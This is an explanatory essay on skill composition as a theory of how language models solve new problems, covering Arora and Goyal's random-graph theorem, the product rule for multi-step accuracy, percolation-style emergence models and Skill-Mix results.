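# Skill composition as a theory of how language models solve problems

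## What does it mean to say that a language model solves problems by composing skills?

Skill composition is a theory of how language models solve new problems. According to the theory, a model learns reusable skills during training, such as adding fractions or joining two database tables, and solves a new problem by combining several of them. Arora and Goyal (2023) formalized the idea mathematically in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, and other researchers have since used it to choose training data and solved examples for prompts. Researchers have not all meant the same thing by "skill", and the theory includes several claims that need different evidence.

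### The basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a stretch of text. Its developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, until it gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next in a huge body of text. This procedure doesn't specify any skills, but Arora and Goyal connect skills to the model's prediction errors. In an example they take from Winograd, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A model that cannot tell who "they" are will often misjudge the words that follow, so training that lowers prediction error also tends to teach the model to work out what pronouns refer to.

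Users can also change what a trained model does without changing its parameters by putting examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with its correct answer, and the query, the question the user wants answered, comes after the demonstrations. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the model recognizing a skill it already learned in training and learning a new one from the prompt. Better demonstrations could raise accuracy in either case, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

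Many prompts ask for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Those steps become part of the model's input, so the model can use the written result of one skill when it applies the next, and readers can see that result.

Outside mathematics, much of the evidence comes from semantic parsing, which means translating sentences into formal programs such as database queries. Programs have visible parts, so an experimenter can control which combinations a model sees in training. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, split their data so that no test program appears in the training set. Compositional generalization is success on a test like this, where the model has seen the parts in training but not the combination.

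### Two worked problems

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni et al., 2024) chains pairs of school mathematics questions so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, the first question is how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, given that 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The answer, X, is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second question. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, Zack's is half the size of Timothy's, and the model has to find the size of Timothy's.

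The unicorn question uses one skill twice, taking a fraction of a quantity. A third of 27 is 9, and two thirds of 9 is 6, so X is 6. The locker question requires a different skill, finding the whole from a part. If 6 is a quarter of the size of Zack's locker, Zack's is 24 cubic inches, and if 24 is half the size of Timothy's, Timothy's is 48. The solver must also substitute 6 for X in the locker question, a step that neither question requires on its own. A solver who recognizes that the locker question involves fractions, but multiplies by them as in the unicorn question, gets 6 × ¼ × ½ = 0.75 cubic inches.

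The database question comes from a basketball collection that Bogin and colleagues use. It asks for the number of games played in Kobe Bryant's records with 3 assists, and the program, lightly tidied, is

`listValue(getProperty(filter(getProperty(kobe_bryant, reverse player), num_assists = 3), num_games_played))`

The operations run from the inside out, with each result passed to the next operation. The inner `getProperty` starts from Bryant and follows the "player" link backwards to every record that belongs to him. `filter` keeps the records with 3 assists. The outer `getProperty` reads the number of games from the remaining records, and `listValue` returns it. The order matters here, unlike in the unicorn problem, where the multiplications give 48 in any order. Reading the number of games before filtering would leave only those numbers, with no assist counts to filter on.

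### Four claims under one name

"The model composes skills" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

Saying that a language model solves problems by composing skills can mean that tasks decompose into skills. This is a claim about problems, and it could be true even if language models didn't exist. It risks being empty, because anyone can divide any problem into pieces after the fact. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, recall linguists' similar worry that the principle of compositionality can become trivial without a prior theory of the parts and how they combine. A decomposition is useful only if its pieces recur across problems and help predict, for example, which problems will be hard. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities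 of LLMs*, had GPT-4 name the skill behind each of 7,500 competition problems and got about 5,000 different names, so the names recurred fairly little. They became reusable only after GPT-4 merged them into 117 broader groups.

A second claim is that models acquire the skills. Poor accuracy on single-skill tasks counts against it, and so does good accuracy that collapses when someone changes the numbers in the problems. Hosseini and colleagues changed the numbers in 1,200 school problems and found that most models did about as well on the altered questions as on the originals, which suggests that leaked test answers explain little of the models' accuracy. They also found that some models that solve a question alone get it wrong when another question follows it in the prompt. Whether such a model has the skill depends on how many settings one expects the skill to work in, and researchers have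 not agreed on this.

The theory is interesting because it claims that models combine skills in ways they have not seen. Success only on combinations that appeared in training would count against it. *Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of multi-step computation, reports a result that suggests this limit: the sub-computations behind a test problem had appeared in the training data much more often when the model solved the problem correctly than when it failed. But this is a correlation, and a model that composes skills should also do better with parts it has seen before. The result counts against the theory only where the familiar part is nearly the whole problem.

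If a model can handle each part of a combination but fails the whole, that would also count against recombination, but such failures are hard to establish. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems into milestones and looked for cases where a model solves every milestone alone yet fails the full problem, even when given the milestone answers. In a set of problems selected to expose such gaps, they found this on 24–37% of problems, depending on the model, after removing suspected grading errors. They could not test the final step, which joins the milestones into the answer, because showing it would have given the answer away, so some of these failures may come from one hard skill that they did not measure.

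Finally, the phrase can mean that the skills exist as parts inside the model. *Break It Down* (2023) gives a common definition, in which a compositional system implements discrete functions that are modular to some degree. Test scores can't show whether a model has such parts. Vegner and colleagues draw a parallel with animal research, where some animals passed a test of "same" and "different" by responding to how varied the items were, without understanding the relation.

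If a model answered correctly without computing the intermediate result, that would count against its using separate internal parts on that task. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports such answers. When a small Llama model finds a word's antonym and gives it in Spanish, the researchers can read the English antonym in the model's internal state partway through. When the same model gives the birth year of a film's director, they find no readable trace of the director, even in cases where the year is right. A missing trace is weaker evidence than a found one, because the director might be represented in a form their method cannot read, but a second method and an intervention on the model gave similar results.

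The claim about recombination presupposes the two claims before it, but the claim about internal parts is less closely connected to them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that systematic behaviour requires systematic representations, so on their view sufficiently systematic behaviour would be evidence of internal parts. A model that behaved systematically without such parts would refute their argument, so researchers have to examine a model's internals to find out whether it has them.

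### Five things called a skill

Arora and Goyal assume that some set of skills exists, without listing them, and that an unknown process draws a few at random and turns them into a text that can't be understood without all of them. Each skill is a node in a graph, connected to every text that requires it. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on this framework, specifies that skills are procedures, not facts. Tests like the one about the film director's birth year therefore don't quite fit the theory, because much of what they measure is recall.

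The graph leaves out how the skills are combined. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks is to add 10 to a number and double the result, which turns 699 into 1,418. Doubling first and then adding 10 gives 1,408. Both problems need the same two skills, so they look identical in this kind of graph.

Didolkar and colleagues keep even less, since each problem gets only one skill name. Some of these names refer to a combination of skills. Their list for school mathematics has "multiplication_and_addition" and "addition_and_multiplication" as separate skills, but nothing indicates that the word order represents an order of operations.

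For Bogin and colleagues, a skill is a small connected piece of a program, such as `filter` with the `getProperty` directly inside it. The skill includes how neighboring operations connect, but not how distant ones do.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, preserve the most structure. Their skill is a function with defined inputs and outputs, and a problem is a graph in which each node is one use of a skill and each arrow carries a result to the node that needs it. For a node v that uses skill k, they write

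x_v = ψ_v(ℓ_v, results of the nodes that feed v), and z_v = f_k(x_v).

Here ℓ_v is what the problem statement supplies at that point, ψ_v assembles the input x_v, and z_v is the output. For Zack's locker, ℓ_v is "a quarter", the incoming result is 6, and the output is 24. The unicorns and lockers together form a chain that switches skills midway. Other problems branch. To count the gray square cats that are looking at a mouse, a program must find the cats and the mice separately before checking which cats are looking at a mouse.

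In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) derive skills from a model's activations, the numbers in its layers as it processes a text, rather than from human definitions. They look for the directions along which the activations differ most between texts. One direction in Llama3-8B separates symbolic calculus from conceptual reasoning about things like graphs. For mathematics, they average the activations over all the words of a solution, which discards where in the solution each one occurred. The average may still carry some information about order, because each activation depends on the words before it, but the method does not represent order explicitly.

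| Meaning of "skill" | Source | What a problem becomes | Order and connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node in a statistical graph | Arora and Goyal | An unordered set of skills | Neither |
| Local structure of a program | Bogin and colleagues | Small overlapping pieces of a program | Both, between near neighbours only |
| Label written by a model | Didolkar and colleagues | One name | Neither |
| Function in a dependency graph | He and colleagues | Uses of skills joined by arrows | Both, across the whole problem |
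| Direction in a model's activations | Kang and colleagues | A score on each direction | Neither explicitly |

An experiment that uses labels or unordered sets can therefore show that it matters which skills a problem needs, but it cannot describe how the model connects them. Software developers have lately begun using "skill" in another sense. *SkVM* (2026) defines a skill as a package of instructions and supporting files that an AI agent can load. These packages are outside the model and have little to do with the theory.

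### The product rule

The usual way to judge how well a model combines skills is to compare its score with the product of its success rates on the individual skills. If a problem needs k skills, and the model succeeds at them independently with probabilities p₁, …, p_k, it solves the problem with probability p₁ × … × p_k. At 90% per skill, the expected score is 81% for two skills and about 35% for ten. Hosseini and colleagues apply this rule to their chained pairs of questions and define the reasoning gap as the actual score minus S₁ × S₂, the product of the model's scores on the two questions separately. A model that scores 90% on each question and 70% on the pairs has a gap of −11 percentage points.

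*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the number of steps at which success drops below half. This is ln 0.5 / ln p, rounded up, which gives 7 steps at 90% single-step accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Because success depends so steeply on single-step accuracy, a small error in measuring it can cause a much larger error in the prediction. If the true accuracy is 92% but is measured as 90%, the predicted success rate for ten steps is 35% instead of 43%.

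A result below the line suggests that the model has trouble combining the skills. Most models that Hosseini and colleagues tested fell below it, which they attribute to distraction by the extra text and poor work on the second question. The inference can be quite strong when a problem needs only two skills. Suppose each skill fails 10% of the time inside the combined problem, just as it does alone. Even if the failures never coincide, they spoil at most 20% of problems, so the model must score at least 80%. A score of 70% therefore means that at least one skill fails more often in the combined problem than it does alone. With ten such skills, the score could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how often the failures coincide.

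Results above the product rule's prediction are common in some settings. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of dependent jobs on simulated web services. For chains of 20 jobs, excluding two chains that no model completed, the product rule predicted 41.4% success and the models reached 74.4%. The paper gives two reasons. First, the grader checks only the last job and the earlier jobs its result depends on, so a run can pass without completing every job. Second, a model that copes with the early part of a simulated world tends to cope with the rest. Only the second reason concerns competence, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

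Averaging can create the same impression. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the problems and gets each step right 80% of the time on the other half, with steps independent within each problem. Its average success rate is 90% per step, which would predict that it completes 35% of ten-step problems, but it actually completes about 55%. Wan and colleagues partly guarded against this by estimating success rates separately for each model and each simulated world.

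The chance of an error at one step can depend on whether the previous step was correct. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. For a given average error rate, this clustering slightly raises whole-problem scores, because more of the errors fall in problems that already contain one. If those two rates stay constant, about 73% of ten-step problems are completed without an error, compared with 72% if errors were independent.

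Accuracy on a whole task falls much sooner if the model gets less accurate at each step as it goes. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total without writing out any reasoning. The best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tried was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy on the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% per step, that would have taken 69 steps. Step accuracy declined partly because the task was long and partly because the model's earlier mistakes were still in the text, though models that reason before answering largely avoided the second effect. Accuracy on a long task can therefore fall below 50% even when every step uses the same simple skills.

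The rule also assumes that one error makes the whole attempt fail. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better than the rule predicts, but such repairs may be uncommon. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failed runs, it doesn't show how often a repair lets a run succeed.

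Hosseini and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by counting only the cases where the model got the first question right in the combined prompt. Once the model has found the 6, it only has to substitute it and solve the locker question. A model that can solve locker questions on their own should therefore do about as well here, but several models did worse.

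## How could a model learn combinations it has never seen?

Combinations of skills quickly outnumber the texts in any training set. With 10,000 skills, there are 10⁸ ordered pairs and 10¹⁶ ordered groups of four, so a model that handles most groups of four cannot have learned each one from examples. Linguists call a similar puzzle the poverty of the stimulus. Noam Chomsky argued that babies hear too little language to learn it from exposure alone, and concluded that humans are born with a universal grammar. Innate grammar can't explain what language models do, because they start training from random parameters.

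Arora and Goyal assume the scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers add parameters and data. They then work out what the shrinking errors imply about skills, without analysing what happens inside the network during training.

### From prediction errors to wrong answers

Developers score a model's predictions by its cross-entropy loss. For each word of a text that the model did not train on, they take the probability p that the model gave to that word, and they average log(1/p) over all the words. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a human writer could continue most sentences in several ways. The rest, the excess cross-entropy, comes from the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Arora and Goyal use a scaling law that other researchers measured on the Chinchilla family of models:

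L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (words and pieces of words), and 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. Increasing both tenfold lowers the loss by only 7%, to 1.73, but halves the excess, to 0.12. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings show up in the excess, which would explain why a small change in total loss can accompany a large change in what the model can do.

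To connect excess cross-entropy to understanding, Arora and Goyal imagine inserting multiple-choice (cloze) questions into each text at test time. After the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, the question might be who feared violence, with the two groups as the options. A model that gives each option 50% has a loss of log 2, all of which is excess because a human is certain of the answer. They assume that a model's average loss on such questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess cross-entropy on ordinary text.

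The theory needs a model's loss on questions about a text to halve when its excess loss at predicting words halves, but the proven result is weaker. If the model's excess loss at some word is ε, there is a two-option question about that word which the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). Because of the square root, halving ε lowers this bound by only about 30%. The question is also artificial, since it sorts the whole vocabulary into two lists and the model has to pick the list that contains the next word. Multiple-choice questions also suit some skills badly. For example, a question about irony has to explain the joke in one of its options.

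Later work such as *Skill Neologisms* also assumes that closed questions can test understanding, but the evidence on whether loss tracks task performance is mixed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) collects studies in which accuracy on a task levelled off while loss kept improving, and others in which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Those studies used fixed benchmarks, whereas Arora and Goyal let the test questions vary with the model so that these can target whatever it misunderstands. This makes their assumption easier to believe, but it also means the theory predicts little about any particular benchmark.

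### Texts, skills and competence

The theory treats language as an enormous collection of text pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Each piece needs k skills, drawn independently at random, and the skill graph links the piece to those skills. In the simplest version, every skill is equally likely and every text has equal weight. The number of skills can be very large, as long as it is far smaller than the number of possible texts.

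A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the questions in a random text that needs that skill. Its competence on a tuple of up to k skills is its success rate on the questions in texts that need every skill in the tuple. A text that needs five skills therefore counts towards five single skills and ten pairs. If the model answers a question wrong, the error counts against all of them, even if the model has mastered four of the skills and failed only on the fifth. This scoring understates competence, but it lets Arora and Goyal avoid defining what a skill is or what combining two of them involves.

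A text counts as wrong and belongs to the error set if the model's total loss on its questions is at least ½. If the average loss per text is δ, the error set contains at most a share θ = 2δ of the texts. An average loss of 0.05 gives θ = 0.1, so the model may fail on up to a tenth of the texts.

### Why an average is not enough

Arora and Goyal warn against converting the average loss on texts directly into failure rates on skills. The model has trained on texts from the same skill graph, so where its remaining errors occur may depend on the graph in ways nobody understands. The analysis therefore has to allow for errors anywhere.

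In the simplest version, if the error set contains 10% of the texts, it also contains 10% of the links between texts and skills, so the failure rate averaged over all skills is 10%. But a model with that average could still be very bad at some skills. If all the links from the error set led to the same fifth of the skills, the model would fail on half of the texts linked to those skills and on none of the texts linked to the others.

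For that to happen, every text in the error set would have to draw all its skills from the weak fifth. If each text draws eight skills at random, the chance that all eight come from a given fifth is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000, so such texts could not fill an error set of 10%. The random-graph argument proves this rigorously.

### The random-graph argument

Arora and Goyal's Theorem 8 uses two numbers, α and β, with β > 1 and αβ < 1. It guarantees that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have at most a share βθ of their texts in the error set, whichever texts the error set contains, provided that

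H(θ) + kθ · [H(βα) − βα log(1/α) − (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) is the binary entropy. The condition becomes easier to read with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(βα‖α) = βα log(βα/α) + (1 − βα) log((1 − βα)/(1 − α))

Splitting each logarithm of a fraction into two gives −H(βα) + βα log(1/α) + (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α)), which is the square bracket with its sign reversed. The condition is therefore equivalent to

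kθ · KL(βα‖α) > H(θ)

The proof compares the number of ways to place the errors with the probability of any one bad placement. With n texts, there are about 2^(H(θ)n) possible error sets of share θ. For any one of these sets and any group containing a share α of the skills, each of the set's kθn links leads into the group with probability α. The skills in the group have an average failure rate of βθ only if the group receives a share βα of those links instead of α, which has probability about 2^(−kθn · KL(βα‖α)). If the condition holds, this probability is so small that the expected number of bad cases, summed over all possible error sets, is close to zero. The choice of group adds little to the count because there are far fewer skills than texts. A random graph therefore almost certainly contains no bad case, wherever the model's errors fall.

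For θ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and base-2 logarithms, H(θ) = 0.469. With k = 8, kθ is 0.8, so the divergence must exceed 0.469 / 0.8 = 0.586. It reaches that value at βα ≈ 0.613, where β ≈ 3.07 and βθ ≈ 0.307. At least 80% of the skills therefore have no more than about 31% of their texts in the error set. With k = 16, the divergence must exceed only 0.293, which it reaches at βα ≈ 0.485, and this share of texts falls to about 24%. With k = 2, the divergence would have to exceed 2.34, but its maximum for α = 0.2 is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32, so the theorem does not improve on the 50% bound from counting links.

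These guarantees are modest, and they leave out a fifth of the skills. They are also somewhat loose, as a direct count of the worst case shows. With eight skills per text, the average text uses 1.6 skills from a given fifth of all skills, while the tenth of texts that use that fifth most average about 3.7. If the model fails on exactly those texts, the skills in that fifth fail on about 23% of their texts, which is 3.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.3 times the average rate of 10%. With sixteen skills per text, the averages are 3.2 and 6.2, and the failure rate is 19%.

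The guarantee improves with k because the mix of skills varies less between texts when each text draws on many skills, which limits how far errors can concentrate on one group of skills. Arora and Goyal therefore predict that, at the same loss, texts that need more skills, such as college texts, should teach skills better than primary-school texts do. They knew of no scaling-law study that had separated texts by quality in this way.

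Making the model bigger also helps, because it shrinks the error set. With k = 8, cutting that set from 10% to 5% of texts lowers the 31% figure to about 16%.

### From single skills to combinations

The argument extends to pairs of skills with a little more work. Suppose developers scale up a model until its loss halves, shrinking the error set from θ to θ/2. We then join the test texts at random in pairs, keep all their questions, and count a joined text as wrong if the model fails on either half. The model fails on each half at most θ/2 of the time, so it fails on at most a fraction θ of the joined texts.

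A joined text uses 2k random skills, or k random pairs. With pairs in place of single skills, k and θ have the same values as for the smaller model, so Theorem 8 gives the same guarantee. If the theorem guarantees that the smaller model's error set contains at most 31% of texts for 80% of single skills, it guarantees the same limit for 80% of pairs with the larger model.

The proof joins texts only as a device, since two unrelated texts side by side don't require combining their skills. The relevant pairs consist of two skills from the same half of the joined text. When k is even, the skills within each half can form such pairs, and the argument holds.

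The same reasoning works for larger tuples. When the loss falls to 1/k′ of its former value, the guarantee that held for single skills holds for tuples of k′ skills. Increasing parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, so each tenfold increase doubles the size of the tuples, from one skill to two, four and then eight. Arora (2023) presents this doubling as the main result in a short talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*.

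Arora and Goyal give the example of 10⁴ skills and a model that became good at single skills after training on 10¹⁰ tokens. Training on 10¹³ tokens is three tenfold increases, each of which doubles the number of skills the model can combine, so a suitably larger model should be about as good at most 8-tuples of skills. (In the Chinchilla formula, a thousandfold increase divides the data term by 6.9 and the parameter term by 10.5, so dividing the loss by 8 is a fair approximation.) There are (10⁴)⁸ = 10³² ordered 8-tuples. Even if every training token were a separate text with a different 8-tuple, the training data would contain only one 8-tuple in 10¹⁹. Ignoring the order of the skills leaves about 2.5 × 10²⁷ sets of eight, still far too many for the model to have seen.

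Suppose every text uses exactly eight skills. A new test text then almost certainly has a combination that was absent from training, so a model with low loss on new texts must already be succeeding on unseen combinations. This conclusion doesn't need the theorem's random-graph argument, which instead rules out the possibility that the remaining errors are concentrated on particular skills or smaller tuples of skills. The theory takes the ability to generalize from the scaling law, which is a measured fact about new text. What the law implies about skills depends on whether real texts mix skills in the way the theory assumes.

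### How much depends on the assumptions

In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024), Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician then at Microsoft Research who did not work on the theory, said its assumptions "are not crazy by any means". The boldest assumption is that the skills a text requires are chosen at random and independently of one another. Arora and Goyal defend it by pointing out that readers have to work out what a pronoun such as "they" means in texts about all kinds of situations, which require all kinds of other skills. But skills surely cluster by topic too. A text about surveys is more likely to require both percentages and sampling than percentages and poetic metre.

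The counting argument can hold even when skills cluster somewhat by topic. Suppose the 10,000 skills fall into 100 topics of 100 skills, and each text draws its eight from a single topic. That leaves about 2 × 10¹³ possible sets of eight. A corpus of 10¹³ tokens, at 100 tokens per text, contains 10¹¹ texts, so it omits more than 99% of the sets. With 1,000 topics of ten skills, however, there are only 45,000 sets, and the corpus could include each one many times. A model could then do well on new texts without encountering a new combination.

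Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news, science and code, as long as each cluster mixes its skills at random. But the scaling law describes the loss over all text, not within each cluster. If mathematics made up 5% of the test texts, a model with θ = 0.1 could fail on all of it. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within a cluster.

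Skills may also be less distinct than the count of 10³² suggests. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites one analysis that traced the differences among 29 models on 27 tasks to three factors, and another that identified eight core skills from 60 models and 44 tasks. Factors that explain why some models outscore others needn't be the only abilities the models have. But if there were only eight skills, there would be just 8⁸, or about 17 million, ordered 8-tuples, and a large corpus could cover them all. Even with more skills than that, the more they overlap, the easier it is for a model to handle a "new" combination.

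*What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that the order in which models learn skills is stable across model families. Arora and Goyal's theory could partly explain this, because it predicts that models master frequent skills sooner. But it doesn't explain why some skills start to improve just as others finish improving, a pattern that *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes in neural networks and calls the Domino effect.

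The skill graph also leaves out how skills combine. The dependency graphs of He and colleagues include this, but they describe tasks and don't explain how a model learns to do them. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) proves that several specialized models, merged by combining their scores for each possible next word, can combine their skills correctly under certain conditions. One condition is that the text so far always determines which single skill applies next. A calculation with separate steps might satisfy this, but the sentence about the councilmen doesn't, because working out who "they" are takes grammar, an understanding of "because" and knowledge of demonstrations at once.

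The theory takes the scaling laws as given, but a smooth fall in loss is, on its own, weak evidence that a model is acquiring the kind of skills the theory describes. *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* reports that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, also follow scaling laws when they learn to predict random walks on graphs, even if the data contain no power laws. A random walk involves nothing like irony or causation. The theory therefore has to rely on its assumption about cloze questions to connect falling loss to skills.

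Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only texts from the same distribution as the training data, as Arora and Goyal acknowledge. Outside that distribution, even mild changes can matter. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers learned arithmetic from artificial data, and changes at test time such as adding more numbers to a sum could cause lasting errors. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that standard mathematical theories of generalization are also limited to stable environments, whereas people often cope with radically different ones.

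The restriction also limits what the theory's best-known test, Skill-Mix, can show. In Skill-Mix, a model writes a short text that uses several randomly chosen skills, but the theory is about answering questions on existing texts, and Arora and Goyal leave generating text to future work. Skill-Mix results can therefore make the theory more plausible, but they don't test its theorem directly.

Much of the early attention to the theory came from the dispute over whether language models are "stochastic parrots". The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues coined the phrase in a 2021 paper, where they argued that such models only recombine language they have seen, without reference to meaning. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the models cannot merely be mimicking their training data, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called Skill-Mix the most rigorous method he had seen for showing that GPT-4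 was more than a parrot. The counting argument is evidence against the idea that models store whole combinations and repeat them. It is weaker evidence against the claim about meaning, because the theory defines understanding a text as answering multiple-choice questions about it.

### Theories with a sharp threshold

In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence extends gradually to larger tuples of skills, whose size doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. Other researchers have kept the graph of texts and skills but added an account of learning, and in their models competence improves abruptly.

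Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, imagine a learner that can pick up a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill in that text. It starts with the texts that need a single skill. Each skill it learns may leave another text with only one unfamiliar skill, and so it continues until it has learned everything or gets stuck. Engineers use the same procedure, called peeling, to recover missing data in certain error-correcting codes. If a text needs c skills on average and there are R training texts for every skill, the share p of new texts that the learner fails to understand settles at the largest solution of

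p = 1 − exp(−c · exp(−cR(1 − p)))

With c = 3, the learner fails on about 86% of new texts when R is 1.0, but on only 18% when R is 1.1. The extra 10% of training text is enough to set off a cascade in which each new skill makes others learnable. The model explains how a learner could acquire skills suddenly, but it assumes that the learner understands a text as soon as it knows all the skills in it, without having to learn how to combine them.

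Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, treat composition as something a model has to learn. In their theory, a language model learns small units called concepts from texts through a process called peeling, and the number of concepts it can learn is proportional to its size. Concepts give the model basic skills, and more advanced skills also require simpler ones. Two skills at the same level become linked once the training texts have brought them together often enough, provided the model has the prerequisites for both.

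They then assume that combination is transitive. If the training data combine skill A with skill B, and B with C, the model can combine A with C even though it has never seen the two together. It can therefore do any task whose skills are all connected by chains of links. This makes composition a question about networks, and random networks have a well-known threshold. While the average skill has fewer than one link, the skills form only small, separate islands. Above one link, a single large island appears. If d is the average number of links per skill, the large island contains a share γ of all skills, where

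γ = 1 − exp(−dγ)

A task that needs m skills is possible if all m are on the large island, so accuracy is at least γ^m. For four skills, this minimum is 0% up to d = 1, 12% at d = 1.5, 40% at d = 2 and 78% at d = 3.

Transitivity is a very strong assumption, and Nayak and Varshney assert it without testing it. With 1,000 skills and three links each, only 0.3% of all pairs are combined directly in the training data, yet about 88% are combinable under the theory. Two typical skills in the largest connected group are about six links apart. A model can plausibly combine fractions with interest rates because it has seen each of them with percentages, but it is much less obvious that this works through five intermediate skills.

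Their theory does explain some things that Arora and Goyal's assumes or leaves out. They derive from the peeling process the rule that developers should increase data and model size in equal proportion, which Arora and Goyal's theory takes from the scaling laws. The theory can also explain plateaus. If a task draws on skills from a few widely separated levels of difficulty, accuracy rises as the model learns the skills at one level, flattens out, and rises again at the next. A plateau may therefore come before another rise or mark the end of improvement, and the theory offers no way to tell which from the curve alone.

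Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, two of whom developed this framework, extend it from training to how a model answers questions. They treat a chain of thought as a partly random path through the skill graph, and calculate how likely the path is to reach the answer and how much computation it takes. In their equations, step-by-step reasoning can produce abrupt gains on tasks where adding parameters no longer helps, and accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. Other researchers had already observed both patterns, so matching them is a weaker test of the framework than predicting something new would be.

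The gradual and abrupt theories predict different curves, but the curves are hard to tell apart. A strict scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump. If a model has to get every digit of an answer right, its score can stay near zero for a long time while its accuracy on each digit improves. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) looked for thresholds in a setting where they could check several measures at once, including the loss. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes. A sentence such as "the man was tall" was valid only if the property suited the entity's class, and the model saw only some of the valid pairs during training.

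A model in this setting can use chains of links much like those in Nayak and Varshney's theory. If it has seen men walking, tall men and tall lawyers, it can infer that lawyers walk. Lubana and colleagues estimated that a model that had only memorized pairs would score about 15% on matching properties to entities at that stage of training, and 20% at best. Their model stayed near that level for a while, then began to improve faster and reached 30–35%. Network theory also predicts when the faster improvement should begin. The number of pairs the model needs to see grows with the square root of the number of entities times the number of properties, so quadrupling the number of properties should double the training needed. When the researchers varied the number of properties, the timing shifted as predicted.

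On another task, putting scrambled sentences back in order, the change also came later as they added properties, but its timing was proportional to the number of properties raised to the power 1.5, which they could not explain. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can learn to accept unseen pairs of words through the partners those words share, at least in a small artificial language. But deciding that lawyers can walk only requires recognizing which words belong together, whereas the locker problem and the basketball query require one skill to produce an intermediate result that the next skill uses.

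## Do models succeed on combinations of skills they have separately?

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that as models grow, they succeed on larger combinations of skills, including combinations absent from their training data. Researchers have tested this on short pieces of writing and on mathematics problems. Arora and Goyal helped design three of the main tests: Skill-Mix, a training experiment based on it, and a set of mathematics questions called MATH².

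### Writing with randomly chosen skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses a list of 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (concluding Q from P and "if P then Q"), and a list of 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test item, a program draws k skills and one topic at random. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, and has to write a text on the topic that illustrates all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. It can then revise its answer once.

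A language model grades each text out of k + 3 points, with one point for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. It grades each text three times, and the majority of the three gradings decides each point. The model under test writes three texts for every draw, and only the best one counts. A score of 50% therefore means that on half of the draws, at least one of the three texts got full marks.

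| Share of draws with full marks (GPT-4 as grader) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The strict version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name. Larger Llama 2 models did better, as the theory predicts. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 5%, 22% and 28% on pairs of skills.

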